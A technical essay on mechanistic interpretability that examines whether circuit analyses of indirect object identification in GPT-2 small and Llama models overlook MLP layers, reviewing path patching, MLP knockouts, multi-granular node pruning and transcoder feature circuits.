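Here $\Delta h$ is the change in the sending head's output, and the sum runs over the MLPs between the two heads. For each MLP $m$, $x_m$ is its normal input and $\Delta x_m$ is the accumulated change to that input. If the sum is near zero, the second head receives the first head's output nearly unchanged, whereas a large sum means the MLPs in between have transformed it. Path patching gives one number in either case and attributes it to the sending head.

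Two MLPs lie between heads 7.9 and 9.9, and eight lie between duplicate token head 0.1 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Wang and colleagues explicitly define direct paths as running "through residual connections and MLPs (but not through other attention heads)", though readers can easily forget the MLPs when looking at a diagram that shows only heads and arrows. Repeating the experiment with the intervening MLPs also held fixed could measure how much they contribute to a link, but Wang and colleagues do not report this.

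The check would be most useful for the early links in the circuit. Induction heads usually copy words, but in this circuit their output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works. They also didn't check whether the weights of the duplicate token heads copy positional information. An MLP might convert between word and positional information, and path patching would still show a direct link between heads.

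### A faithfulness score with every MLP running

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output on three-name prompts from the same template. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. They report that the circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head and token-position pairs.

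Neither figure includes the MLPs, all 12 of which processed the prompt at every position during the test. The 26 heads have about 5.1 million weights and the MLPs have 56.6 million, so MLPs held about 92% of the weights in the nodes the researchers left running. The score of 87% therefore reflects the 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. If an MLP performed an essential step, that step contributed to the score even though the circuit doesn't list the MLP.

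Wang and colleagues' other two tests have the same limitation. For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. For minimality, they checked that each head in the circuit made a difference. MLPs ran normally throughout both tests, so neither could show that the circuit was missing an MLP. The completeness test did find gaps among the heads, since removing some sets of heads left the circuit and the full model differing by as much as 3.09.

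### Knocking out the MLPs

An appendix to the study reports what happened when Wang and colleagues did intervene on MLPs:

| MLPs knocked out | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.56 |
| The first | Negative |
| Any one of the later 11 | Little change |
| All of the later 11 | −1.1 |

These knockouts also use averages from three-name prompts, so the ablated MLPs still add whatever stays constant across the template's prompts. They lose anything that depends on the particular names, places and objects, or on one name appearing twice. Together, the later MLPs must therefore supply some prompt-specific information that the model needs. Testing them one at a time would have missed this, either because the layers can substitute for one another or because many small losses add up. The result rules out the claim that GPT-2 small performs IOI with attention alone.

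But the result doesn't show that MLPs choose between the names. The joint knockout replaces the outputs of 33,792 neurons, eleven twelfths of the model's total, so later heads receive a residual stream unlike anything in training. A model this damaged might fail at almost any task. Knocking out all 144 heads would also destroy the behaviour, but that wouldn't show that every head helps to pick the name.

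Removing the first MLP alone has about the same effect as removing all the others, yet if Nanda is right, it mainly finishes representing each word. A negative logit difference can therefore result from losing something that many tasks need, which could also explain the effect of removing the later MLPs.

A logit difference of −1.1 is also ambiguous. The model could still be predicting a name but choosing the wrong one, or it could be predicting "the" and ranking "John" slightly above "Mary". The probability of the right name, which averages 49% in the intact model, would help distinguish these cases, but the appendix gives only the logit difference for the joint knockout. A control task would help more. If the ablated model could still copy names from earlier in the text but no longer avoided repeated ones, that would suggest the later MLPs are part of the selection mechanism.

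A different experiment in the same study gives better evidence about how the model selects a name. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals to the end of the sentence: which name appears twice, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with their outputs from prompts in which both signals pointed to the other name, and let the rest of the model respond. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, nearly the same size with the opposite sign. Nearly all the information that decides between the names must therefore pass through the four heads, because any substantial route around them would have preserved some preference for "Mary". The head-level account of the choice is therefore well supported, but MLPs could still help compute the signals beforehand or help later heads use them, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that computation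 they do.

Attention alone can perform indirect object identification (IOI), at least when the input is much simpler than English sentences. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs that solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly. GPT-2 small may have learned a different method. MLPs may also matter more in GPT-Neo, a model of the same size. The title of a forum thread, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, describes GPT-Neo as doing the task "via composition of MLPs", but the thread gives no experiment to support this, and its participants consider GPT-Neo unusual in other ways.

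### How later studies treated the MLPs

Wang and colleagues said they did not understand the effect of MLPs and left it to future work. Much of the later work still counts only heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, define a circuit's size as the smallest number of components whose activations, when copied from a second prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer. For IOI, they searched only among heads. Three are enough in GPT-2 small, and two in each of five models that differ from one another only in random seed. This confirms that copying the activations of a few heads can change the model's answer, but it doesn't show what other components the model needs to produce that answer.

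In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) make the stronger claim that MLPs after the first still made "no statistically significant contribution" to the IOI task after GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on it. They trained the model on IOI prompts for up to 100 passes through the data, which raised the logit difference to 26.83, and searched for the circuit at several stages with Wang and colleagues' methods. The circuits grew by adding heads that did the same jobs as the original ones, and each circuit recovered more than 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

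That conclusion seems to rest on patching one MLP at a time. The supporting plots show the effect of patching MLP outputs by layer and token position, and the study reports no joint knockout. Patching one layer at one position is an even smaller intervention than the single-layer knockouts of 2022, which also found little effect. Chhabra and colleagues correctly summarise the earlier result as showing that the later MLPs do not "individually" contribute much, but they omit "individually" from their own conclusion. In the original model, the joint knockout changed the logit difference by about 4.7. Without the same test on the fine-tuned models, it is too early to call their MLPs negligible.

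The same study found a large role for MLPs in the greater-than task, using an automatic method whose graph includes MLPs. After fine-tuning on examples with the wrong answer (an end year earlier than the start year), most attention heads dropped out of the circuit. The MLP in layer 9 switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones. Both the task and the search method differed from the IOI experiments, so it is unclear which difference explains why the study detected a large role for MLPs here.

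Researchers have also started to use the published IOI circuit as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a list of components from a known circuit and asked it to work out what each one does, letting it design its own experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to a description in the original circuit paper. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the list contained 18 heads in six classes, which is Wang and colleagues' circuit without the backup name movers. The study's six tasks cover 139 heads and four MLPs in total, and all four MLPs belong to the greater-than circuit.

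Haklay and colleagues also prompted both models to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. Claude's answer listed most of the heads and their roles. GPT-5's answer gave the general picture and included the claim that "MLPs play a relatively minor role compared to these heads". It also wrongly listed 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and credited the circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. The remark about MLPs is recalled from the literature and adds no evidence about GPT-2.

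This is a problem for grading agents against published circuits. The patching tool in this study accepts MLPs but reports a separate result for each component, so an agent would need another tool to run the joint knockout. Even if it had one and discovered that the later MLPs were necessary for IOI, it would get no credit, because the list has no MLP to explain and the judge can choose only among descriptions of heads. An agent that repeated the published view from memory would lose nothing. A high score therefore shows that an agent agrees with Wang and colleagues about the heads they studied, but it doesn't independently confirm that the MLPs are unimportant.

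Haklay and colleagues recognise that published explanations can be incomplete. They also found that the agent's memory doesn't fully account for its performance, since its IOI score fell substantially when they scrambled most of the experimental results. As an alternative to published answers, they propose swapping the weights of two components and checking whether the model's output changes, on the theory that components with the same job should be interchangeable. So far they have applied this only to attention heads, and their results omit greater-than, the only task in the set whose published circuit includes MLPs.

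## What changes when heads and neurons are pruned together?

A direct test of whole-layer nodes needs a search that can remove an MLP layer, an attention head or a single neuron under the same rules. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, December 2025) describes such a search. It is the closest existing comparison because it runs the joint search and three coarser methods on the same model and tasks.

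### A mask for every layer, head and neuron

The method gives each node a mask, a number between 0 and 1. Nodes come at six levels: attention layers, attention heads, the channels inside heads, MLP layers, MLP neurons (here called hidden neurons), and the 768 output coordinates through which each MLP layer writes to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 55,464 such nodes, few enough to train all the masks at once on one GPU.

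The model processes a clean prompt and its corrupted partner side by side, and each node passes on a mixture of its two activations:

$$h_i = m_i\, h_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_i)\, h_i^{\text{corr}}$$

A mask of 1 leaves the node unchanged, and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the one it would have on the corrupted prompt. Of the three tasks, only the gendered pronoun task is new here. The model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" rather than "she", and the other pronoun is correct for the corrupted prompt.

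Training changes the masks and leaves the model's weights fixed. With the normalisation written out, the loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}) + \lambda \sum_{g} \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{i \in g} P(m_i \neq 0)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's, which is zero when the two are identical. The task term penalises the circuit unless the right answer beats the wrong one by a set margin. The last term is the sparsity penalty. For each level $g$, it takes the probability that each node's mask is nonzero and averages it over the $N_g$ nodes at that level, so 36,864 hidden neurons together count as much as 144 heads. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, and Haider and colleagues used values from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the task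 and model.

During training, each mask is a random variable that is likely to be exactly 0 or 1. Afterwards, the researchers round each mask, and if a layer's own mask is 0, they also remove everything inside that layer.

### Three tasks in GPT-2 small

They compared their method with three others. The first is edge attribution patching, from Syed and colleagues. The second, from *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning*, trains a mask for each edge between heads and MLP layers. The third, DiscoGP, from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), trains masks on edges and individual weights together.

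| Task | Method | Heads dropped | MLP layers dropped | Hidden neurons dropped | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Edge attribution patching | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 |
| | Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 0.169 |
| | DiscoGP | 59% | 0% | 0% | 93.1% | 6.687 |
| | Joint node masks | 76% | 50% | 74% | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| Gendered pronouns | Edge attribution patching | 26% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 0.148 |
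| | Edge Pruning | 72% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.070 |
| | DiscoGP | 14% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 5.090 |
| | Joint node masks | 78% | 75% | 91% | 98.4% | 0.337 |
| Greater-than | Edge attribution patching | 22% | 0% | 0% | 97.1% | 0.086 |
| | Edge Pruning | 75% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0.044 |
| | DiscoGP | 71% | 17% | 17% | 61.5% | 2.812 |
| | Joint node masks | 94% | 50% | 91% | 99.2% | 0.048 |

Edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning drop between 19% and 75% of the heads but no MLP layers. The joint search drops at least half of the MLP layers on every task and about three quarters or more of the hidden neurons.

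Some of the circuits used for comparison perform poorly. The edge attribution circuit for IOI never scores the right name above the wrong one. The study reports in its abstract that it prunes "33.34% more MLPs" in the least favourable setting. That figure is the gap to DiscoGP on greater-than, where DiscoGP's circuit is only 61.5% accurate.

Edge Pruning, the strongest alternative, finds circuits that are about as accurate as the joint ones, and their output distributions are closer to the full model's on all three tasks, though only barely on greater-than. The joint circuit for IOI has a logit difference of 5.01, well above the full model's figure of about 3.2 in the earlier version of the study. The task term in the loss may cause part of this, since it rewards a wide gap between the names whether or not the full model has one. Some of the neurons that the search dropped may therefore have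 been lowering the full model's certainty.

### Does the MLPs' part grow or shrink?

Haider and colleagues describe IOI as "MLP-dominant computation" and write that most MLP layers are essential for it, whereas greater-than can do without most of them. The circuits in their revised tables look different:

| Kept in GPT-2 small | IOI | Gendered pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers (of 12) | 6 | 10 | 5 |
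| Heads (of 144) | 34 (24%) | 32 (22%) | 9 (6%) |
| Head channels (of 9,216) | 1,421 (15%) | 1,246 (14%) | 439 (5%) |
| MLP layers (of 12) | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Hidden neurons (of 36,864) | 9,735 (26%) | 3,291 (9%) | 3,366 (9%) |
| MLP output coordinates (of 9,216) | 3,699 (40%) | 1,261 (14%) | 1,506 (16%) |

The IOI and greater-than circuits keep the same number of MLP layers. The IOI circuit keeps as many attention layers as MLP layers, and nearly equal fractions of heads and hidden neurons. Counting head channels instead would tilt the comparison toward MLPs, and counting output coordinates would tilt it further. The remaining support for the paper's interpretation is that IOI keeps almost three times as many hidden neurons as either of the other tasks. That doesn't make MLPs dominant over attention, but it fits poorly with a circuit diagram made up only of 26 heads.

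By contrast, the pronoun circuit keeps attention in ten layers but MLPs in only three (layers 0, 3 and 7, counting from zero), and just over half of its hidden neurons are in layer 0. Finer nodes therefore don't raise the MLPs' standing on every task, as they should if whole-layer nodes always hid MLP computation. Here a graph of whole layers would have listed all 12 MLPs, most of which turn out not to be needed. The model might use an early MLP to work out which pronoun a name suggests and heads to carry that information to the end of the sentence, but nobody has tested this on the pruned circuit. In the earlier version of their paper, Haider and colleagues guessed instead that choosing between two pronouns needs less computation because the output space is restricted. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists a related circuit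 for gender bias as "21 attention heads and FF sublayers" (FF sublayers are MLP layers), but that circuit comes from a different prompt, about professions.

On the greater-than task, the joint search found a circuit of 9 heads and 6 MLP layers, close in size to the 8 heads and 4 MLP layers that researchers had traced by hand.

The tasks differ in the same way when nodes are counted as usual, with each MLP layer as one node. For IOI, heads are 82 of 94 nodes (87%) in the Edge Pruning circuit and 34 of 40 (85%) in the joint circuit. Attention's share rises from 77% to 91% on gendered pronouns and falls from 75% to 60% on greater-than. (The study's layer-by-layer lists give Edge Pruning slightly fewer heads on pronouns and about twice as many on greater-than. Those counts change its shares to 75% and 86%, but both shifts keep their direction.) Pruning at several levels changes how much of a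 circuit is attention, but not consistently toward MLPs.

In all three circuits, layer 0 keeps more hidden neurons than any other MLP layer: 2,120 for IOI, 1,682 for pronouns and 895 for greater-than. This fits Nanda's view of the first MLP as an extension of the token embedding.

### What counts as a dropped node

Part of the contrast comes from the rule that an MLP layer counts as part of an edge-based circuit if it has even one connected edge. Haider and colleagues also define this condition differently for heads and MLP layers, so a baseline's percentages of dropped heads and dropped MLPs are not strictly comparable. The figures for Edge Pruning on IOI, 43% of heads dropped and 0% of MLPs, are therefore not an exact measure of imbalance.

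The number of edges per node doesn't explain the imbalance, however. In the standard graph of GPT-2 small, each head has between 412 and 434 edges, and each MLP layer has between 157 and 421. Removing edges at random would therefore isolate an MLP layer slightly more easily than a head. Edge Pruning isolated dozens of heads and no MLPs, so it must have kept MLP layers' edges at a higher rate than random removal would, probably because any one of a layer's neurons can make an edge worth keeping.

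The zeros for DiscoGP need a different explanation. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as dropped only when all its incoming weights are gone, and by that rule their own run of DiscoGP on IOI kept all 36,864 hidden neurons. Yu and colleagues report that their DiscoGP circuit for IOI solves the task perfectly with 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges. Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights, so at a density of 1.79% it would keep about 14 on average. If the surviving weights were scattered at random, the chance of a neuron losing all 768 would be about one in a million. A method can therefore remove nearly all of an MLP layer's weights and still be listed in the table as dropping no neurons.

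The KL divergences for DiscoGP are also hard to compare across studies. Haider and colleagues measure over the whole vocabulary and get 6.687 on IOI. Yu and colleagues get 0.020, but they compare only the distributions over the candidate answers, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). A circuit can score well on that measure by matching the full model's relative probabilities for "Mary" and "John", even if it gives some unrelated word a higher probability than either name.

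That earlier version comes closest to a controlled test of granularity, because it compares masks on whole nodes with masks on single weights. When each head or MLP layer had one mask, the IOI circuit kept 84% of the nodes and 71% of the weights, with 99.2% accuracy. When every weight had its own mask, the circuit kept only 1.9% of the weights, with 98.4% accuracy, but those weights were spread over 94% of the nodes. The finer masks therefore removed far more weights but fewer whole nodes. The comparison doesn't separate heads from MLPs, so it can't show which loses more detail when treated as a single unit.

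### What happens to a pruned MLP

The joint search drops six MLP layers on IOI, while DiscoGP drops none. The values that replace pruned components probably explain some of this difference. In the joint search, as in Wang and colleagues' knockouts, a pruned layer still supplies whatever the clean prompt and its replacement have in common. DiscoGP sets pruned edges to zero, so a circuit that lost an MLP entirely would also lose that common part.

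Yu and colleagues measured how closely the replacement activations resemble the originals. On IOI, the activations along an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with their values on the corrupted prompt and 0.597 with their values on an unrelated sentence. They conclude that nodes pruned by patching still carry a lot of information about the task. This doesn't quite follow, because two activations can be nearly parallel while the small difference between them contains all the information that distinguishes "Mary" from "John". However, the high similarity does show that a "dropped" MLP layer still supplies something very close to its normal output.

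The joint search can therefore show that six MLP layers aren't needed to tell the clean prompt from the corrupted one, but not that GPT-2 small could do IOI without them. Zero ablation can cause the opposite error, keeping layers that do nothing specific to the task. Yu and colleagues found that DiscoGP kept all 12 MLP layers on IOI even when it masked only edges, and they wrote that earlier analyses of the task had "largely neglected" the MLPs' role. But a layer that keeps the residual stream in a normal range would also survive their test, whether or not it has anything to do with names.

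DiscoGP's results on factual recall are similarly ambiguous. For prompts such as "The capital city of Canada is", its circuits kept substantially more MLP weights than attention weights, especially in the lower layers, and in the upper layers edges from MLPs to heads outnumbered edges from heads to MLPs. Yu and colleagues take this as support for the theory that early MLPs retrieve a fact and later heads carry it forward. The theory may well be true, but each MLP layer starts with twice as many weights as an attention layer. The last layer of GPT-2 small also has 396 possible edges from earlier MLPs to its heads and only 144 from heads to its MLP, so a random selection of edges there would also contain more from MLPs to heads.

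### The price of a head and the price of a neuron

When a search prunes heads and neurons together, the sparsity penalty determines how many neurons count as much as one head. Haider and colleagues average the penalty within each level and then put the levels on a common scale. If the six levels have equal weight, dropping an attention layer reduces the penalty by the same amount as dropping an MLP layer, since each accounts for one twelfth of three levels. If the penalty simply counted masks, dropping the MLP layer would reduce it almost five times as much, because that layer has 3,841 masks and the attention layer has 781. If the penalty were proportional to the number of weights, dropping the MLP layer would reduce it twice as much.

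Within layers, the averaged penalty for keeping a head and its 64 channels equals the penalty for keeping 512 hidden neurons, although a head has only as many weights as 128 neurons. The search therefore keeps a neuron on much weaker evidence than it requires for a head, and the similar percentages kept for IOI (24% of heads, 26% of hidden neurons) partly reflect this difference. Penalizing by number of weights would raise the penalty on neurons relative to heads and would probably shift the circuit toward attention.

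The study's two versions give an idea of how far the balance can move. The earlier one gave each level its own coefficient, from 0.1 for MLP layers up to 5 for hidden neurons, and produced these circuits in GPT-2 small:

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 heads, 12 MLP layers, 67% of hidden neurons | 34 heads, 6 MLP layers, 26% of hidden neurons |
| Gendered pronouns | 37 heads, 3 MLP layers, 4% of hidden neurons | 32 heads, 3 MLP layers, 9% of hidden neurons |
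| Greater-than | 28 heads, 5 MLP layers, 12% of hidden neurons | 9 heads, 6 MLP layers, 9% of hidden neurons |

"MLP-dominant" was a fair description of the earlier IOI circuit, which had attention in four layers and MLPs in all 12, but it doesn't fit the revised one. The revised circuit is also closer to the full model's output (a KL divergence of 0.466, compared with about 0.6 before), so the extra MLPs weren't necessary for faithfulness. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits can support the same task, and these two circuits are an example.

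The coefficients alone don't explain the change. In the earlier version, keeping an entire MLP layer, with its neurons and outputs, carried a larger penalty than keeping an entire attention layer, yet the search kept every MLP layer. The small coefficient on the MLP layers' own masks may have put too little pressure on the search to switch off a whole layer at once, and other details of training may have changed too. Haider and colleagues tested different values of $\lambda$ and reported accuracy, KL divergence and the total reduction in parameters for each. Plotting the heads kept against the neurons kept over the same range would show how much of the balance comes from the model and how much from the penalty. For now, the pronoun result looks the most secure of the three in GPT-2 small, since both versions kept only three MLP layers.

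At its neuron level, the *CircuitKIT* (2026) library by default defines an MLP "neuron" as one of the residual-stream coordinates that the layer reads from and writes to. GPT-2 small then has 768 MLP units per layer, the same as the number of head channels, instead of 3,072. Matching the counts this way also takes less compute, but the results don't show which hidden neurons did the computation. A researcher who wants to identify those neurons has to change an option.

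Haider and colleagues also acknowledge that node masks identify which nodes survive but not which ones exchange information. If every possible edge between surviving nodes is counted, the IOI circuit keeps 6.3% of the model's edges, more than Edge Pruning's 5.2%. A second round of pruning, on the edges of a circuit that the joint search had already found, cut the share of edges kept from 6.6% to 2.9% and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%. This second round takes little compute because so few nodes remain, but the edges still connect whole heads and whole MLP layers, so the result doesn't show which neuron a head reads from.

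### Larger models and the heads that survive

Haider and colleagues also ran the joint search on GPT-2 XL and on two of Meta's Llama models. Their layer-by-layer results give the following totals:

| Model and task | Attention layers kept | Heads kept | MLP layers kept | Hidden neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, IOI | 29 of 48 | 22% | 34 of 48 | 27% |
| GPT-2 XL, gendered pronouns | 19 of 48 | 5% | 21 of 48 | 7% |
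| GPT-2 XL, greater-than | 4 of 48 | 8% | 24 of 48 | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 7 of 16 | 11% | 12 of 16 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, gendered pronouns | 6 of 16 | 6% | 10 of 16 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 14 of 32 | 9% | 23 of 32 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gendered pronouns | 8 of 32 | 5% | 19 of 32 | 19% |

In every row, the circuit keeps MLPs in more layers than it keeps attention, and it keeps a larger fraction of hidden neurons than of heads. The evidence for an MLP-heavy IOI circuit is thus stronger in Llama than in GPT-2 small. The pronoun task, which favoured attention in GPT-2 small, favours MLPs in both Llama models and is close to even in GPT-2 XL. The low penalty on each neuron could produce some of this tilt toward MLPs. It can't explain why the same task favours attention in one model and MLPs in another, although the researchers also chose $\lambda$ separately for each model and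 task.

All the heads in GPT-2 XL's greater-than circuit are in layers 23, 25, 26 and 28, and each of these layers keeps all 25 of its heads. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is highly localised. However, it would be surprising if comparing two years required every head in four layers and none in the other 44. Perhaps the search kept or removed whole layers without pruning individual heads within them, in which case the 8% in the table overstates attention's role.

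The Llama 1B circuit for IOI can be used to check the older head-level account. It keeps 58 of 512 heads, nearly all of them in layers 8–11 and 14–15, and this pattern was consistent over five runs with different random starts. For each surviving head, Haider and colleagues measured how strongly it attends to each name from the end of the sentence. They also projected its output through the model's last matrix to measure how much it directly adds to the right name's score relative to the wrong one's. Four heads in the last two layers (14.15, 14.31, 15.12 and 15.20) attend to the right name and raise its score, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. The search did not use information about head classes, so finding name movers among the surviving heads is good evidence that name movers matter in Llama too.

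The other classes match less closely. Haider and colleagues call head 15.8 an "S-inhibitor" because it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score directly. The S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small instead change where the name movers attend. Haider and colleagues also describe heads 15.6 and 15.13 inconsistently, in one passage as attending to the repeated name and in another as attending to the correct name and suppressing it.

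The same circuit contains 23,193 hidden neurons in 12 MLP layers. Haider and colleagues suggest that the early layers contribute mainly through their MLPs, but they analyze the roles of only the heads. Dividing the MLP layers into neurons greatly changed the list of components, but they still explain how Llama picks the name in terms of attention.

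## Do feature-level circuits confirm the head-level accounts?

The joint search left 23,193 unlabelled neurons in Llama's IOI circuit. Transcoder features are usually easier to label than neurons, so a circuit built from them could describe what the MLPs do in as much detail as what the heads do. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, built such circuits in GPT-2 small for IOI, induction, and tracking whether a token is inside brackets. Most of the heads in their IOI circuits were already in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This overlap is good evidence for what those heads do but much weaker evidence about MLPs, because the earlier circuit contains only heads.

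### How a transcoder edge gets its weight

Each transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector $e$ determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder vector $d$ is what it adds to the residual stream when active. If $x$ is the stream as it enters the MLP, feature $j$ has the activation

$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

An earlier feature $i$ at the same position has already added $z_i d_i$ to $x$, so its contribution to feature $j$ is

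$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If feature $i$ has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the edge has a weight of 1.5. The model also rescales the stream before each layer, but the calculation treats that scale as a constant. The dot product comes from the trained weights, so only the activation depends on the prompt, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out.

An ordinary MLP has no such constant. An earlier feature affects the layer's output through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the residual stream. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames do the same on another. With transcoders, a researcher can compare the dot products directly. Dunefsky and colleagues also took the dot product of one first-layer feature's encoder vector with every token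 embedding. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

If feature $i$ is at an earlier position $s$, an attention head has to carry its output to position $t$. The edge weight then includes the head's attention weight and its value and output matrices:

$$A_{ts}\, z_i\,(e_j^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_i)$$

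With an attention weight of 0.8 and a bracketed product of 0.5, the feature with activation 3 contributes 1.2. The edge is linear only because the calculation fixes $A_{ts}$ at its value from the forward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also fixes attention weights this way, although its nodes are neurons.

Fixing the attention weights leaves out why a head attends where it does. For IOI that is most of the explanation, because fixing the name movers' attention to "Mary" largely settles the choice between the names. Ge and colleagues therefore also trace the attention scores. A score is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes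 a similar step that Anthropic researchers later added to their graphs.

To find a circuit, Ge and colleagues work backwards from the output and drop any feature whose attribution score is below a threshold. They drop it before passing credit to earlier features, so a feature gets no credit for influence that runs through a dropped node. The scores at the graph's inputs add up to the part of the output that remains. Evaluating the circuit this way requires no ablation, so backup heads cannot take over. However, the published algorithm compares signed scores with a positive threshold, so it also drops features that lower the output on balance. That may be why their IOI results include no counterpart to the negative name movers.

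### The same heads with different features

Ge and colleagues traced IOI on two prompts and matched the main groups of features to heads:

| Feature group | Heads that Ge and colleagues name | Of these, in the same class in Wang and colleagues' circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Association | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 8.10 (as S-inhibition heads) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
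| Preceding | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | 2.2 (as a previous token head) |

Seven of the ten heads are in the original circuit, and 4.1 may be a misprint for 4.11, which would make eight. Ten heads picked at random from the model's 144 would include about two of the circuit's heads. But the table leaves out all three duplicate token heads and most of the heads in the larger classes.

The two prompts differ only in the order of the first two names:

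- When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to
- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to

The answer to both is "Mary", and GPT-2 small gets both right. The same heads take part each time, but Ge and colleagues found that the features passing between them differ:

| Position | "When John and Mary" | "When Mary and John" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Consecutive Entity: a name that follows "and" | Centered Entity: an important name at its first appearance |
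| Token after the first "John" | "and": the current word is "and" | "And"-Connected Entities Preceding: a pair joined by "and" came just before |
| Second "John" | "And" Induction: "and" followed this name last time | "And"-Connected Entities Induction: the end of a joined pair followed this name last time |
| Final "to" | Consecutive Entity Association: look for the name after "and" | Centered Entity Association: look for the important name |

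When John comes first, the second "John" makes an induction head attend to "and", the word after the first "John". Induction heads normally help to predict the next word, and here the head raises the score of "and", which is the wrong continuation. The signal is still useful because it shows that the repeated name came before "and", so the answer must be the name after it. The association heads carry this information to the final "to", and the name movers attend to the position with the Consecutive Entity feature and copy "Mary".

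This can't work when Mary comes first. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so nothing computed at "Mary" can reflect the "and" that follows it. According to Ge and colleagues, the model instead marks "Mary" as a name likely to matter later, using a Centered Entity feature. The first "John" is now followed by "went", where another feature records that a joined pair has just ended. The model retrieves this information at the second "John", and the name movers attend to the Centered Entity feature. That feature is a less reliable cue, because an earlier sentence might contain another important name.

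Ge and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call the features in the two circuits "completely different", since their appendix lists several that do the same job in both, including those for the words "John", "and" and "Mary". The features that determine which name to retrieve do differ, and they add to the head-level account by showing what form the induction heads' positional signal takes, which Wang and colleagues had left open. On these two prompts, at least, the signal indicates where the repeated name first appeared relative to "and".

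The appendix is less informative about MLPs because it describes each group of features by function, without giving layers or indicating which groups come from MLPs. Features that only identify the current word may well come from the first MLP, as they do in the induction example below. Consecutive Entity features combine "this word is Mary" with "the previous word was 'and'". A later MLP could do this, since both pieces of information are already in the residual stream at "Mary", but confirming it would require checking the weights.

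### First-layer MLP features in induction and brackets

Ge and colleagues do give numbers for induction. They studied the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." and a feature in the attention output that predicts a single capital letter. At the second "Web", this feature raises the score of "M", copying the letter that followed the first "Web".

A single feature from the first MLP, which responds to the token "M", contributes 35.0% of the induction feature's activation. Seven other features contribute 33.0%. They come from the first attention layer and the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 (counting from zero), and they identify the token as "M" or as a single capital letter. Ge and colleagues don't say how the 33.0% divides between attention and MLPs, so the total MLP contribution is unknown.

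Most of this input reaches the induction feature through head 5.1. The MLP feature identifies the token and the head moves that information to the second "Web", so removing either would break the path. The 35.0% credited to the MLP therefore overlaps with the head's contribution, and attention's share isn't simply the remaining 65.0%.

MLP features also help determine where head 5.1 attends. Its query at the second "Web" depends on "Web" features from the MLPs in layers 0 and 1. Its key at the first "M" depends on features, mainly from head 2.2, indicating that the previous token was "Web". This supports the usual description of induction, in which a previous token head feeds an induction head. The MLP features supply the identities of the tokens to match and copy.

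The bracket example shows more clearly why these percentages can't be read as the MLPs' share of the computation. Ge and colleagues traced a feature in layer 1's attention output that is active inside square brackets, using the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". Its main input is a first-layer MLP feature for the opening bracket, and on average 83.8% of that input arrives through head 1.1. The opening-bracket feature accounts for 104.1% of the activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". The last figure is so high because an inner bracket has just closed, and a feature for "]", also from the first MLP, lowers the activation through the same head. The net activation is therefore less than a third of the positive input.

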